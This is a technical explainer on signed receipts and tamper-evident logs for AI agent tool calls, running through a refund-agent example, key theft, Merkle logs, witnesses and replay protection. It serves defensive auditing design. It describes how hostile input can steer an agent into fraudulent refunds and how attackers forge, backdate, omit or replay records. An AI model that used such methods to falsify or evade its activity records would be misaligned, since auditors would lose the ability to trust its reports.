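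Signatures from both sides of the call are stronger evidence than a signature from one. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the caller add its signature to the same canonical record of the call. In Signet, a software project that Figuera describes, the MCP server signs the response with its own key, although Figuera's comparison table marks Signet as lacking receiver signing. If the refund agent and the payments service have both signed for $120, neither can later produce a jointly signed receipt for $190 without the other's key. Either can still refuse to sign, leaving the other with a record signed by only one side.

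The designs respond differently to the five kinds of compromise:

| Signer | What a valid signature proves | What lets an attacker forge receipts | If a thief uses a copied bearer token elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's key signed this account | The agent's key or host; hostile input, if the model writes the account | No receipt |
| Runtime | The runtime's key signed this record of the call | The host, or any theft of the runtime's key | No receipt |
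| Receiving service | The service's key signed this record of a call made with this token | None of the five; the attacker needs the service's own key | A genuine receipt that names the agent |
| Agent and receiving service | Both keys signed the same record | None of the five alone; the attacker needs both keys | A receipt without the agent's signature |

Hostile input can cause a harmful refund under any of these designs, and the receipt will record the refund accurately if the signer observed the call. An attacker who steals the issuer's key can put a false identity into a genuine receipt but can't use the key to forge the receipt's signature. The attacker can also undermine agent signing if auditors rely on the issuer to tell them which key belongs to the agent.

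### A formal definition of agent non-repudiation

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) defines what a record of an agent's actions would have to achieve. Most of the paper is about proving that scientific results came from real computations, but it extends the idea to agents.

The definition starts with a rule *D* that selects the actions that someone must account for, such as all refunds. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to *D* if, for every executed action *x* with *D*(*x*) = 1, the record contains an entry that binds together three things:

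- the identity of the agent that performed the action
- its content, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- its position in the order of the session

If any party, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these after the session, a verifier must reject the record and locate the altered entry.

Keita and Homan add a condition called completeness by construction, under which the system must make it impossible for a selected action to take effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this condition, since a bug could skip the entry. Read strictly, the condition conflicts with the requirement to record outputs, because an entry written before the refund cannot contain its result. To meet both requirements, a system would need to write one entry before the action and another after it.

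A single receipt cannot establish the order of actions in a session, because that requires linking receipts together. Agent and runtime signing both fail the other requirements when the operator holds the key, since the operator could alter an entry and sign it again. NABAOS receipts also lack a field for the agent's identity.

Receiver signing comes closer, because the agent and its operator cannot alter what the service has published. But the payments service in Figuera's protocol pays the refund before it writes the receipt, so a crash between the two steps would leave a refund without a receipt. In addition, the rule *D* could cover only calls to services that take part. Adding the agent's signature would make the content harder to dispute but would not solve either problem.

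Keita and Homan designed their own system, K-Veritas, to meet the definition. An outside service signs the start and end of each session, and a hook in the agent's runtime adds an entry to a hash chain before each selected action. The service receives only hashes, so it can't check whether an entry is true. The hook runs on the agent's host, so an attacker who controls the host could disable it or give it false data. Keita and Homan acknowledge a similar limit in their experiment recorder, which cannot prevent tampering by a compromised operating system.

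### Actions without a receipt

Valid receipts show that certain records are genuine, but not that those records cover every action. Suppose the refund agent paid three refunds on Tuesday but the runtime made receipts for only two. Both receipts pass every check, and the auditor sees the same thing he would if only two refunds had been paid.

Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, assuming that the audited company writes and signs its own records and may leave actions out. The claim might be "Marsh approved every refund". In one case, the agent paid two refunds and Marsh approved both. In another, it also paid a third without approval and left no record. The company's records are identical in both cases, so any method that reads only those records must give the same answer in both. "True" would be wrong in the second case and "false" would be wrong in the first, so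 the only sound answer is that the records cannot settle the claim. Better signatures don't help, because the missing refund doesn't change any signed record.

The auditor needs a record written by someone other than the company, in which every refund must appear, such as the payments service's list of refunds. Comparing that list with the receipts reveals refunds without receipts and receipts without refunds. Confirming the claim requires evidence about every refund, but a single refund can disprove it if a complete approval log shows that nobody approved that refund.

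Zhao cites *Hearsay*, in which Dai and colleagues made 28 test changes to agents' logs, some of them omissions and some fabrications. A hash chain that the agent's own runtime kept over its log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28. The test is small, but the proof would predict the hash chain's failure to flag omissions.

An independent record still has to identify the agent. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an email gateway lists four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's validly signed log lists only three. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so the mismatch proves that a message is missing from the log but not that the agent sent it.

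Receiver-signed receipts can also leave gaps in the record. An agent that avoids participating services generates no receipts. A log operator can also return only ten of an agent's twenty receipts, and the shop could not tell from those ten valid receipts that others were missing. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, publishing each receipt in several independent logs, or having the log operator sign a statement that the response is complete. Sello's first version does not guarantee completeness.

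### The internet drafts and their standing

Farley's draft, Acta, and Sahu's Agent Action Receipts both describe a small JSON record signed with Ed25519, a widely used public-key signature scheme. Both formats let a verifier check receipts offline using only the records and a public key obtained elsewhere, and both can link each receipt to the previous one with a hash. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) also proposes signed, canonical JSON records in a hash chain.

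The two drafts differ in what a receipt records. Farley's main type records a policy decision, so a receipt marked "allow" shows that the shop's policy permitted the refund but not that the payments service paid it. Showing the payment takes a second receipt after the call. Sahu puts the attempted action and whether it succeeded into one record. The drafts also use different fields and canonical forms, so software written for one cannot verify receipts from the other. Sahu cites seven other drafts that propose some form of chained record for agents.

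None of these is a standard. The IETF lists Farley's June version as an individual document with no publication stream or intended status. Microsoft's lesson describes the draft as "currently in the standards process", which makes it sound further along than it is. Farley lists 11 implementations, but at least four only read receipts, store them or supply policy decisions. Sahu reports that commercial software for macOS already uses the other format. A company could reasonably adopt either format for its own records, but it shouldn't expect an outside auditor's tools to support it.

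### Storing content or only hashes

Both drafts keep most content out of receipts. Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments but, somewhat inconsistently, allows an optional preview of the first 256 characters of a tool's input or output. Sahu recommends identifiers, counts and hashes over message text or personal data. Companies may keep receipts for years and send them to outsiders, so anything in them can spread further than it would in an ordinary log. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that even logs of this kind can retain sensitive text or identifiers that others can link, and calls for access controls and limits on retention.

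A hash alone can fail to hide the data it was made from. An outsider who knows the order number and the format of the refund request can work out the amount, because there are only 20,000 possible amounts up to $200 and a computer can hash all of them almost instantly to find the match. Farley proposes, as an option, combining each field with its own random value of at least 16 bytes before hashing it. The shop can then disclose the amount and its random value to an auditor, who can confirm that they belong to the receipt without seeing the other fields.

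This privacy makes later investigations harder, because a hash can confirm that a document is the original but nobody can recover the document from it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a verifier that recomputes the hash from the retained material and compares it with the recorded hash. If the shop deletes customer emails after 90 days and discovers a run of fraudulent refunds on day 120, its receipts will show when each refund happened and which agent made it, but not the hostile sentence that caused the fraud. Investigators could test a suspected email against the hash only if they found an exact copy elsewhere.

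Leaving a call's arguments out of the record can also make it impossible to check whether the agent was authorized to make the call. Zhao notes that the agent draft adopted by the WIMSE group lists seven minimum fields for audit records, which include the action requested but not details such as its recipient. An auditor who knows only that the agent "sent a refund" cannot tell whether the refund was within the $200 limit.

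Zhao advises keeping only the fields that an auditor needs to decide the claim. For the coffee grinder, the shop could sign the order number and the $120 in readable form and include only a hash of the customer's email. It would store the email itself under restricted access for at least as long as someone might take to notice a bad refund.

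## Keeping the record trustworthy after a key is stolen

Suppose a thief copies the shop runtime's signing key at 14:20 on Monday 9 November. The shop discovers the theft at 15:00 on Wednesday and revokes the key at 17:00. In the meantime, the thief can sign a receipt for a refund that never happened. He can date it the previous Friday, because the signer fills in the time. The signature is valid and the date is earlier than the theft, so an auditor who goes by that date will accept the receipt.

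The auditor could reject everything the stolen key ever signed, but that would discard the genuine receipts too. To keep them, the auditor needs evidence that each one existed before 14:20 on Monday, and the thief must be unable to produce that evidence with the key.

### What a hash chain leaves open

In a hash chain, each receipt contains the hash of the previous one, so changing a receipt without the signing key invalidates its signature and breaks the link from the next receipt.

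A thief who has the key and can edit the stored log can repair both. Suppose he wants to change the amount in receipt 3 of a log of eight:

1. He changes receipt 3 and signs it again.
2. He puts the new hash of receipt 3 into receipt 4 and signs that again.
3. He does the same for each later receipt, up to receipt 8.

The new chain passes every check. An attacker can also delete receipts from the end without the key. If he deletes receipts 7 and 8, the other six still link correctly because no receipt refers to a later one.

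Someone outside the shop who had kept the hash of the original receipt 8 could easily detect both changes, since that hash depends on every receipt before it. Kodathala's gateway chains its audit log the same way and exposes the latest hash so operators can store it in an external append-only medium. Without that copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log undetected. The chain covers hashes of the contents, so operators can erase old contents without breaking it.

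An outside copy of the hash doesn't reveal refunds that the shop never recorded. Zhao's proof about missing records applies to independent checkpoints too.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

An auditor who has only the last hash of a chain must fetch all the later receipts to check an early one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the receipts in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of website certificates and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. With eight receipts, the tree looks like this:

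```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

At the bottom of the tree, h3 is the hash of a zero byte followed by receipt 3. One level up, h34 is the hash of a byte of value one followed by h3 and h4. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a receipt.

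An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the tree. For receipt 3, the log operator sends h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes receipt 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already trusts, receipt 3 is in the log. Each proof in this tree contains three hashes, which take 96 bytes at the common hash size of 32 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to each proof, so a proof for a log of a million receipts needs at most 20.

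A consistency proof shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Its length depends on where the earlier tree ended:

| Receipts under the earlier root | Hashes that prove consistency with the tree of eight | Number of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | h3, h4, h12, h5678 | 4 |
| 4 | h5678 | 1 |
| 6 | h56, h78, h1234 | 3 |

The second case is the shortest because the earlier root is h1234 itself, so the auditor only has to combine it with h5678. In the third case, the auditor first combines h1234 with h56, which must give the earlier root. The auditor then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678, which must give the new root.

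If the thief changes receipt 3 after the auditor has saved the root of the first four, he cannot produce a valid consistency proof without finding two inputs with the same hash. But if he controls the log and its signing key, he can build a new tree from false receipts and present it to an auditor who has never seen the old root and so cannot check the new tree against it.

### Witnesses against a split history

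A dishonest log operator can also keep two trees, showing one to the payments service and the other to the auditor. Both might begin with the same seven receipts, but the eighth is a refund of $140 in one and $190 in the other. Each tree only grows, so all its proofs are valid. Laurie and colleagues warn that this practice, called equivocation, can defeat their auditing methods. Their protocol has no remedy of its own, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

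Independent witnesses reduce that dependence. A witness is a service that remembers the latest root it has seen from a log. When the log grows:

1. The operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof from the root that the witness last signed.
2. The witness checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and remembers it.

An honest witness that has signed the tree with the $140 refund will refuse to sign the tree with the $190 refund, because no valid proof connects them.

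Verifiers still have to decide how many witness signatures to require. According to Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum*, each verifier in Sigsum, one system of this kind, has a policy that lists the log and witness keys it accepts and sets a quorum, the number of witness signatures it requires. With three witnesses and a quorum of one, a dishonest operator could get a different witness to sign each of two conflicting histories. With a quorum of two, the two histories would need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, at least three would have to sign both.

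Witnesses check how the log grows but not whether its entries are true. A site about such logs, transparency.dev, gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness would also approve a tree that contains the thief's forged receipt. Someone at the shop must still read the log for refunds that nobody recognises, and doing so could also reveal the theft sooner.

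Public witnesses developed around software distribution. OmniWitness, which transparency.dev describes as the first significant witness network, covered several software logs, including Sigstore's. Figuera's protocol for agent receipts uses Sigstore's log as its reference log, so agent systems may be able to use some of the same infrastructure.

### A time from an outside clock

A timestamp authority receives the hash of a record, adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The signature proves that the record existed by that time, but not when it was created or that its contents are true.

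If the thief backdates a receipt to the previous Friday but has it timestamped on Tuesday, the timestamp will show Tuesday. The auditor can catch him as long as the shop normally has its receipts timestamped at once and the auditor doesn't trust receipts without a timestamp.

A transparency log can also provide the time. In Figuera's protocol, a registry lists when each compromised key was revoked. Verifiers reject a receipt if the log added it at or after that time, and ignore the time the signer wrote in it. Figuera proposes this to stop backdating, and knows of no earlier log or receipt system that works this way.

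If the shop followed this rule and listed 17:00 on Wednesday as the revocation time, verifiers would still accept everything logged in the two days after the theft, including the forgeries. Figuera acknowledges that receipts from this period remain exposed. The shop could instead list its estimate of the theft time, but verifiers would then reject two days of genuine receipts along with the forgeries.

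Delays in logging create a similar problem. If the runtime signs a genuine receipt at 14:10 on Monday but the log adds it at 14:25, the auditor can't tell from the time whether it's genuine or forged. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing multi-agent systems, proves security only for messages covered by a commitment that the system published before the attack. An attacker who takes over the live recorder can still delete messages that no published commitment covers yet, so the publishing interval limits the loss. If the shop published a root every hour, it could lose up to an hour of receipts.

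The choice of outside party also matters. Amazon's CloudTrail protects its customers' cloud logs with hashes, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that an auditor must trust Amazon as the operator, and that this trust fails if Amazon is a party to a dispute. Timestamp authorities and transparency logs also depend on designated organisations. The paper's own design publishes its commitments on a blockchain.

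### Replacing the key and erasing the old one

Timestamps and witnesses help an auditor recognise a backdated receipt. Forward-secure signing takes away the means of making one, because the signer replaces its key at regular intervals and erases the old one. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a version that changes the key after every log entry:

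1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key, *A*₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry *j*, it encrypts the entry and hashes the result together with the previous chain value to get a new chain value, *Y*ⱼ. It then uses the current key to compute an authentication code, *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ).
3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", *A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.
4. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log later.

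A thief who takes over after entry 500 finds only *A*₅₀₁. He can compute all the later keys and write whatever entries he likes from then on. But he would have to reverse the hash function to get *A*₅₀₀, so he can't forge entry 500 or anything before it. He can delete old entries, but he can't close the log properly at an earlier point, because that would also require an erased key. If he gets in before the machine has finished step 3, he also has the key for the latest entry.

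Schneier and Kelsey say that no method can protect entries written after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it. Preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Detection has to wait until the logging machine next contacts the trusted one, so they recommend more frequent contact where compromise is more likely. They also suggest that machines enter each other's latest chain values in their logs, so that a thief would have to alter several logs to hide a change.

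Because this version uses shared keys, the trusted machine could forge the log itself. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) gives a public-key version. The private key changes at regular intervals, but the public key stays the same, so verifiers don't need a new one each period. The security proof assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. If the shop changed its private key every hour on the hour, the thief could sign for the period that began at 14:00 on Monday and for later ones, but not for Monday morning or the previous Friday.

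All of this depends on every copy of the old keys being gone. If the shop keeps a backup of the whole machine from the previous Friday, a thief who finds the backup gets Friday's key and can forge every record from Friday on.

A thief may damage old entries instead of forging them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) points out that earlier methods only detect that someone has altered the log. It adds a way to identify which entries from before the alteration are still genuine, so investigators do not have to discard the whole log.

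### Which receipts survive the theft

The table below covers a case in which the shop knows the theft happened at 14:20 on Monday. The thief has the signing key and can edit the shop's stored log, but he doesn't control any outside service.

| Protection | Receipts the auditor can rely on | Receipts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures alone, or a hash chain that only the shop keeps | None | All, whatever their dates |
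| A Merkle root that witnesses sign every hour | Those under the root signed at 14:00 on Monday | All others |
| An outside timestamp on each receipt | Those with a timestamp before 14:20 on Monday | All others, including any without a timestamp |
| Forward-secure signing with a new key every hour | Those signed for periods that ended by 14:00 on Monday | Those signed for the 14:00 period or later |

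"Rely on" here means only that the thief did not use the stolen key to create or change the receipt. The runtime may still have recorded something false, or left something out, before the theft.

Revoking the key on Wednesday signals verifiers to stop accepting new signatures from it, but does not help distinguish Tuesday's genuine receipts from the forged ones. The auditor can still check Tuesday's refunds one by one against the payments service's own records.

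Combining forward-secure signing with witnessed roots helps because they cover different attacks. If the thief deletes Monday morning's receipts, forward-secure signing prevents him from writing replacements, but an auditor with no other record may not know how many there were. A root witnessed at 14:00 that day would show that the log had been longer, but it could not restore the missing receipts.

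### When nobody knows the time of the theft

Every cut-off in that table depends on the theft time, which investigators often have to estimate. If the thief had the key by Monday evening but investigators date the theft to noon on Tuesday, they will accept a forged receipt with a genuine timestamp from Monday evening. Forward-secure signing has the same weakness, because the thief already had Monday evening's key. It is safer to set the cut-off at the last moment when investigators can show that the key was still secure, although this puts more genuine receipts in doubt.

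A case from 2020 shows how much such estimates can change. DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, ran a public certificate log called CT2. It used the log's key to sign promises that a certificate was in the log or soon would be. On 3 May, Rowley (2020) reported for DigiCert in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that an attacker had broken in at 7 pm the day before through Salt, the software that managed the log's servers. He said any promise signed after 7 pm was suspect.

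Less than two hours after that message, Rowley moved the cut-off back to 17:00:02, the time of the last root known to be good. Promises signed after that time did not appear in any tree that DigiCert had signed before the break-in. Rowley doubted that the attacker had taken the key, since the attacker had made no effort to hide, but he had no proof either way and treated the key as stolen. The time zone of the cut-off is uncertain, because Rowley confirmed that his times were in Mountain Standard Time, while DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) gives the cut-off as 5 pm Mountain Daylight Time, which is an hour earlier.

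Google's Chrome browser used a much later cut-off. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) announced that Chrome would continue to count promises in existing certificates if the log had signed them by 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when it stopped taking new entries, about a day after the break-in. When asked about the gap, O'Brien explained that an earlier date would have broken certificates without making users safer, because Chrome already required promises from more than one log. He said the date was not a judgement about when anyone had misused the key. O'Brien also mentioned a possible date months earlier, when the log first ran the vulnerable software.

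The defensible cut-offs in this one case therefore ranged from months before the break-in to a day after it. Chrome could use the latest one because every certificate was also recorded in a second log. The shop could get similar protection by sending each receipt to two independent logs, but only against the theft of a log's key. If the thief has the runtime's key, both logs will accept the receipts he forges.

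### What agent systems use now

Toraman's draft for agent receipts builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF design for registering signed statements in transparency logs. Its receipts are hash-chained and carry sequence numbers. A verifier must have the whole chain from the first receipt, and must reject the chain if a number is missing or repeated, a link is broken, or an agent's key identifier changes partway through.

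The draft adds checkpoints, separately signed statements of the chain's latest number and hash, to reveal when the end of the chain is missing. A verifier that receives no checkpoint must report that it can't tell whether someone cut off the end. However, the party under audit often supplies the checkpoint and could leave out the newest one in favour of an older one, which remains valid because checkpoints don't expire.

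The draft states plainly what it does not guarantee:

- It cannot address a thief who signs with the victim's own key under the victim's own identifiers.
- Signers choose their own timestamps, and a chain can pass every check even if its times run backwards.
- It has no mechanism for revoking a key, and changing to a new key means starting a new chain.
- It cannot detect a signer who shows different histories to different people, unless someone puts the two side by side. Registration in a log helps only if somebody also monitors that log for consistency, which the draft does not require.

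Registration would at least provide evidence from outside the shop. But nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering these receipts with an external service, and the reference software does not yet produce all the fields that registration requires. Until then, the shop could get a rough form of forward security by starting a new chain with a new key every day and erasing the old key. It would also need an outside record of which key belonged to which day. Someone who stole the key on Monday then couldn't forge the previous Friday's chain.

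*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes working software that keeps a Merkle log of an agent's tool calls. A separate program sits between the agent and its MCP tools, signs a receipt for each call and adds the receipt to the tree. It also signs each log entry's position, its links to the chain and the current root. The signing key stays outside the agent's process, and the program removes it from the settings it passes to the tool servers.

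Maxwell tested the log in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Check inclusion proofs for 200 receipts | All 200 valid |
| Alter each of the 200 receipts | All 200 rejected |
| Add 100 entries from four parallel threads | Chain intact across all 100 |
| Make 40 tool calls, including failures and crashes | All 40 receipts valid, and no key reached a tool server's settings |

These results show that the software detects changes by someone without the key. No reported test gives the attacker the key or removes entries from the end of the log. The program writes its log to a local file and signs the roots with its own key, so a thief with that key and access to the file could rebuild the tree and sign new roots. Maxwell does not describe any outside witness that would detect this.

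The software also can't protect the key from an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel. If the operator stores the key in a file, another program running under the same user account could read it even without kernel control, so Maxwell advises giving the signing program its own account or container. Operators can change keys and link the new log to the old one, which would limit backdating if they also erased the old key. Sending each new 32-byte root to an outside witness would prevent most of the remaining backdating and require sending little data.

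## Rejecting a captured request that is sent again

The payments service has to decide at once whether a request is new, while an auditor may have weeks to judge a record. Suppose the refund agent signs a request to refund $85 for a kettle on order 4633, and the service pays. An accomplice of the customer, who can read traffic inside a proxy in front of the service, copies the signed request and sends it again a minute later. If the service checks only the signature, it pays another $85.

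Checking the signature can't detect this replay, because the copy contains the same message and signature as the original. The check is a calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, so it gives the same result however many times the request arrives.

Encryption makes requests harder to copy, but *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) points out that it protects only one connection at a time. A request may cross several connections, for example when a gateway decrypts it and passes it on. Anyone who controls the gateway, or who can read a log that stores whole requests, can copy the request.

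### The verifier's checks in order

For the kettle refund, the runtime would sign the type of request, the service's address, a hash of the order number and amount, the time and a nonce. The payments service would then take these steps:

1. It checks the signature with a public key that it already trusts for this agent. If the agent uses a key-bound token, the service also confirms that the token belongs to that key.
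2. It confirms that the signed address is its own. Without this check, another service could pass on a request that the agent had sent to it.
3. It confirms that the signature covers every part of the request it will act on. It also hashes the order number and amount it received and compares the result with the signed hash.
4. It confirms that the request is not too old or dated too far in the future.
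5. In one atomic step, it records the nonce together with the agent's key, or rejects the request if that pair is already on record.
6. It pays the refund.

"Atomic" means nothing can come between looking up the nonce and recording it. Suppose two copies of a request reach two of the service's computers in the same millisecond. If each computer looks up the nonce first and records it afterwards, both may find it missing and pay. A database that refuses duplicate entries lets only one copy through.

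The order of the early steps matters less. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, checks a signed request's expiry time before verifying its signature, which takes more computation. A service should still record the nonce only after all the other checks. If it recorded nonces from unverified requests, anyone could fill its memory. An attacker who learned a nonce early could also use it first, and the service would then reject the genuine request.

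### Timestamps, nonces, challenges and counters

Nonces are not the only way to recognise a repeat. The alternatives differ mainly in what the service has to remember and whether the agent has to contact it first:

| Method | What the service remembers | Extra round trips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp alone | Nothing | None | A copy works until the time limit |
| Timestamp and a nonce that the agent picks | Each nonce, until its request is too old | None | All the service's computers need the same records |
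| One-time challenge that the service picks | Each challenge it has issued but not yet accepted | One, unless an earlier reply supplied the challenge | The agent can't send a request until it has a challenge |
| Counter | The highest number accepted from each key | None | Requests that arrive out of order fail |

A timestamp alone may be enough for requests that do little harm when repeated, such as fetching a public web page. It isn't enough for refunds, because an accomplice can resend the request within a minute, while the timestamp is still valid.

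Backman and colleagues describe how a service can answer a suspicious request by asking for a new signature over a nonce the service chooses. Someone who has only a copy of the earlier request can't produce that signature. This challenge gives stronger evidence that a request is new, because the agent can't have signed it before the service chose the nonce. It also works if the agent's clock is wrong.

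Counters need far less memory than nonces, because a service with 1,000 agents stores 1,000 numbers however many requests they send. But if 40 copies of the refund agent share one key, they have to coordinate their numbering, and request 501 will fail if request 502 arrives first. A service can accept requests that arrive slightly out of order if it also remembers which of the last hundred or so numbers it has seen. If each copy has its own key, the copies don't need to coordinate.

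### How long to keep a nonce

The service can delete a nonce once the request would fail the time check anyway. Suppose a request is valid for *V* seconds after the time written in it, and the service tolerates a clock error of *E* seconds in either direction. The service will accept a request dated *t* from *t* − *E* until *t* + *V* + *E* on its own clock. It may therefore have to keep the nonce for:

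*V* + 2*E* = 300 + (2 × 30) = 360 seconds

At 1,000 requests a second, the service needs room for 360,000 nonces. If each entry has a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte deletion time, the entries take up 14.4 megabytes before database overhead, which is very little for a modern server.

Without the clock allowance, the service could delete a nonce while it would still accept the request. If the runtime's clock is 30 seconds fast, a request it signs at 12:00:00 will be dated 12:00:30, and the service will accept it until 12:06:00. A service that deleted nonces after five minutes would delete this one at about 12:05:00, and the accomplice would have a minute to send his copy.

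Attackers can also try to fill the memory that stores nonces. Fett and colleagues advise services to reject unnecessarily long identifiers or store only their hashes. Limiting requests from each key also helps. If the memory fills up anyway, a payments service should refuse new requests, because deleting nonces early would let old requests through again.

### Replay checks in DPoP

DPoP, the design by Fett and colleagues that binds a token to a key, requires a new signed proof with every request. For the kettle refund, the main part of the proof might look like this, with the long values shortened:

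```
{
  "jti": "e1j3...EB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.example/refunds",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "ath": "fUHy...Eo"
}
```

The fields are a unique identifier, the type of request, the address, the time in seconds since 1970 and a hash of the token. The address leaves out any query string, which is the part after a question mark. The token hash prevents a thief from combining the proof with a different token. If the agent held one token for Marsh and another for her manager, both bound to the same key, a proof captured with Marsh's token would not work with the manager's.

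DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) requires services to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, but doesn't require them to remember identifiers and reject repeats. Fett and colleagues describe this single-use check as very strong protection that may be impractical when several servers behind one address share no memory. A service can therefore follow the standard and still accept the accomplice's copy, which includes both the token and the proof. Because the proof doesn't cover the request body, he could also change the order number and amount.

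If the service does track identifiers, it will reject the copy once the original has arrived. An accomplice who controls the proxy could get around this by holding back the original, changing $85 to $185 and sending the altered version first. The service has not seen the identifier before, so it accepts the request. Preventing this requires a signature that covers the request body, which DPoP allows only as an extension.

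Services can also require a nonce of their own:

1. The service rejects a proof that has no nonce and includes one in its error reply.
2. The runtime signs a new proof containing that nonce and tries again.
3. The service can put the next nonce in a successful reply, so later requests need no extra round trip.

Unlike a one-time challenge, this nonce can be used repeatedly until the service replaces it, so the service still has to track identifiers to catch repeats. The nonce limits how far ahead someone can prepare proofs. In an example from Fett and colleagues, a bank employee signs proofs on a work computer and takes them to another machine to use later, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The service rejects those proofs if they lack its current nonce.

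### HTTP Message Signatures and Web Bot Auth

The standard by Backman and colleagues lets the signer choose which parts of a web request to sign. For the kettle refund, the signed text could be:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example
"@path": /refunds
"content-digest": sha-256=:9f3c...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest");created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
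  nonce="k7Qd...";keyid="refund-agent-3"
```

The first three lines give the type of request, the host name and the path. The fourth is a hash of the body, and the last lists the signed parts, the times, the nonce and the key. The signature always covers the last line, so a thief can't extend the expiry time or replace the nonce. The service must also hash the body it received and compare the result with the signed hash. If it checks only the signature, a thief can replace the body and leave the old hash in place.

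Web Bot Auth applies this standard to crawlers and AI agents that visit websites. Its purpose is to let a site recognise who sent a request, and it does not give the sender permission to do anything. A refund would still need a token. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* describes its use for verifying bots and signed agents. An IETF working group took over the design in September 2026, in a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The rules had changed since the version that Meunier and Major published in early August:

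| Part of the request | Early August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Host name or full address | Required | Required |
| Creation time, expiry time, key identifier and protocol label | Required | Required |
| Address where the agent publishes its keys | Recommended | Required |
| Type of request and path | Recommended for a narrower signature | Recommended for a narrower signature |
| Nonce | Recommended | No rule of its own, but a site may ask for one |
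| Hash of the body | Optional | Optional |
| Other headers | Optional | Optional |

A revision of 18 August removed the nonce recommendation and left replay protection to the general standard, which describes nonces but does not require them. An agent can therefore comply with the September draft even if its signature covers little more than the host name.

The accomplice's options depend on what the agent signed. The table assumes that the service accepts the copied token with any valid signature from the agent:

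| Signed parts | What the accomplice can do before the signature expires |
|---|---|
| Host name only | Send any type of request, with any content, to any path on that host, as often as he likes |
| Host name, type and path | Change the order number and amount, and repeat the request |
| Host name, type, path and body hash | Repeat the $85 refund |
| Host name, type, path and a nonce that the service records | Change the refund, but only if his version arrives before the original |
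| All of these, with the service recording the nonce | Nothing, once the original has arrived |

A signature over the path alone does not cover the query string, so a service that reads an amount from the query string needs a signature over the full address or over that value.

Meunier and Major warn about signatures that cover only the host name, which their June version did not do. They keep wider coverage optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory body hash would make agents hold whole uploads in memory before sending them. That is reasonable for a crawler, but a payments service should require signatures to cover every part listed in the last row of the table.

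The longer a signature is valid, the more nonces a service has to remember. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. At 1,000 requests a second, with the same allowance for clock error, a service would have to remember about 86 million nonces to catch every repeat. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a sample request that includes a nonce and is valid for an hour. That shorter lifetime would reduce the figure to 3.7 million. Cloudflare's published checks list the expiry time as the protection against replay, but it doesn't stop a copy that arrives before the signature expires.

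A website may also verify one signature and then give the agent a session credential, to avoid verifying a signature on every request. Anyone who copies that credential can use it without the agent's key. Meunier and Major advise that the credential should not outlast the original signature or allow more than the signature covered.

Another approach would tie each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so a service could reject a copy sent over a different connection without keeping a list of nonces. Rundgren (2025) quotes a request for comments on a draft of this kind. A service behind a proxy would need the proxy's help, because the agent's connection ends at the proxy.

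### Several regions and lost caches

A nonce cache, the service's store of recent nonces, protects only the computers that check it. Suppose the payments service runs in Virginia and Frankfurt, with a separate cache in each. The original request goes to Virginia, and the accomplice sends his copy to Frankfurt, where the cache doesn't yet contain the nonce. With five separate caches, the service could pay the same refund five times. Copying entries between regions in the background helps, but the accomplice can still succeed if his request reaches Frankfurt before the nonce is copied there.

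The service has several ways to close this gap:

- It can keep one cache for all regions, although every request then waits for a reply from wherever the cache is.
- It can assign each agent's key to one region and send all of that agent's requests there.
- It can give each region its own address. Frankfurt would then reject a request signed for Virginia at the second check, before looking at the nonce.

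The August draft lets websites choose between a global store, a local cache and no uniqueness rule. A local cache may be acceptable for a news site that only wants to recognise a crawler.

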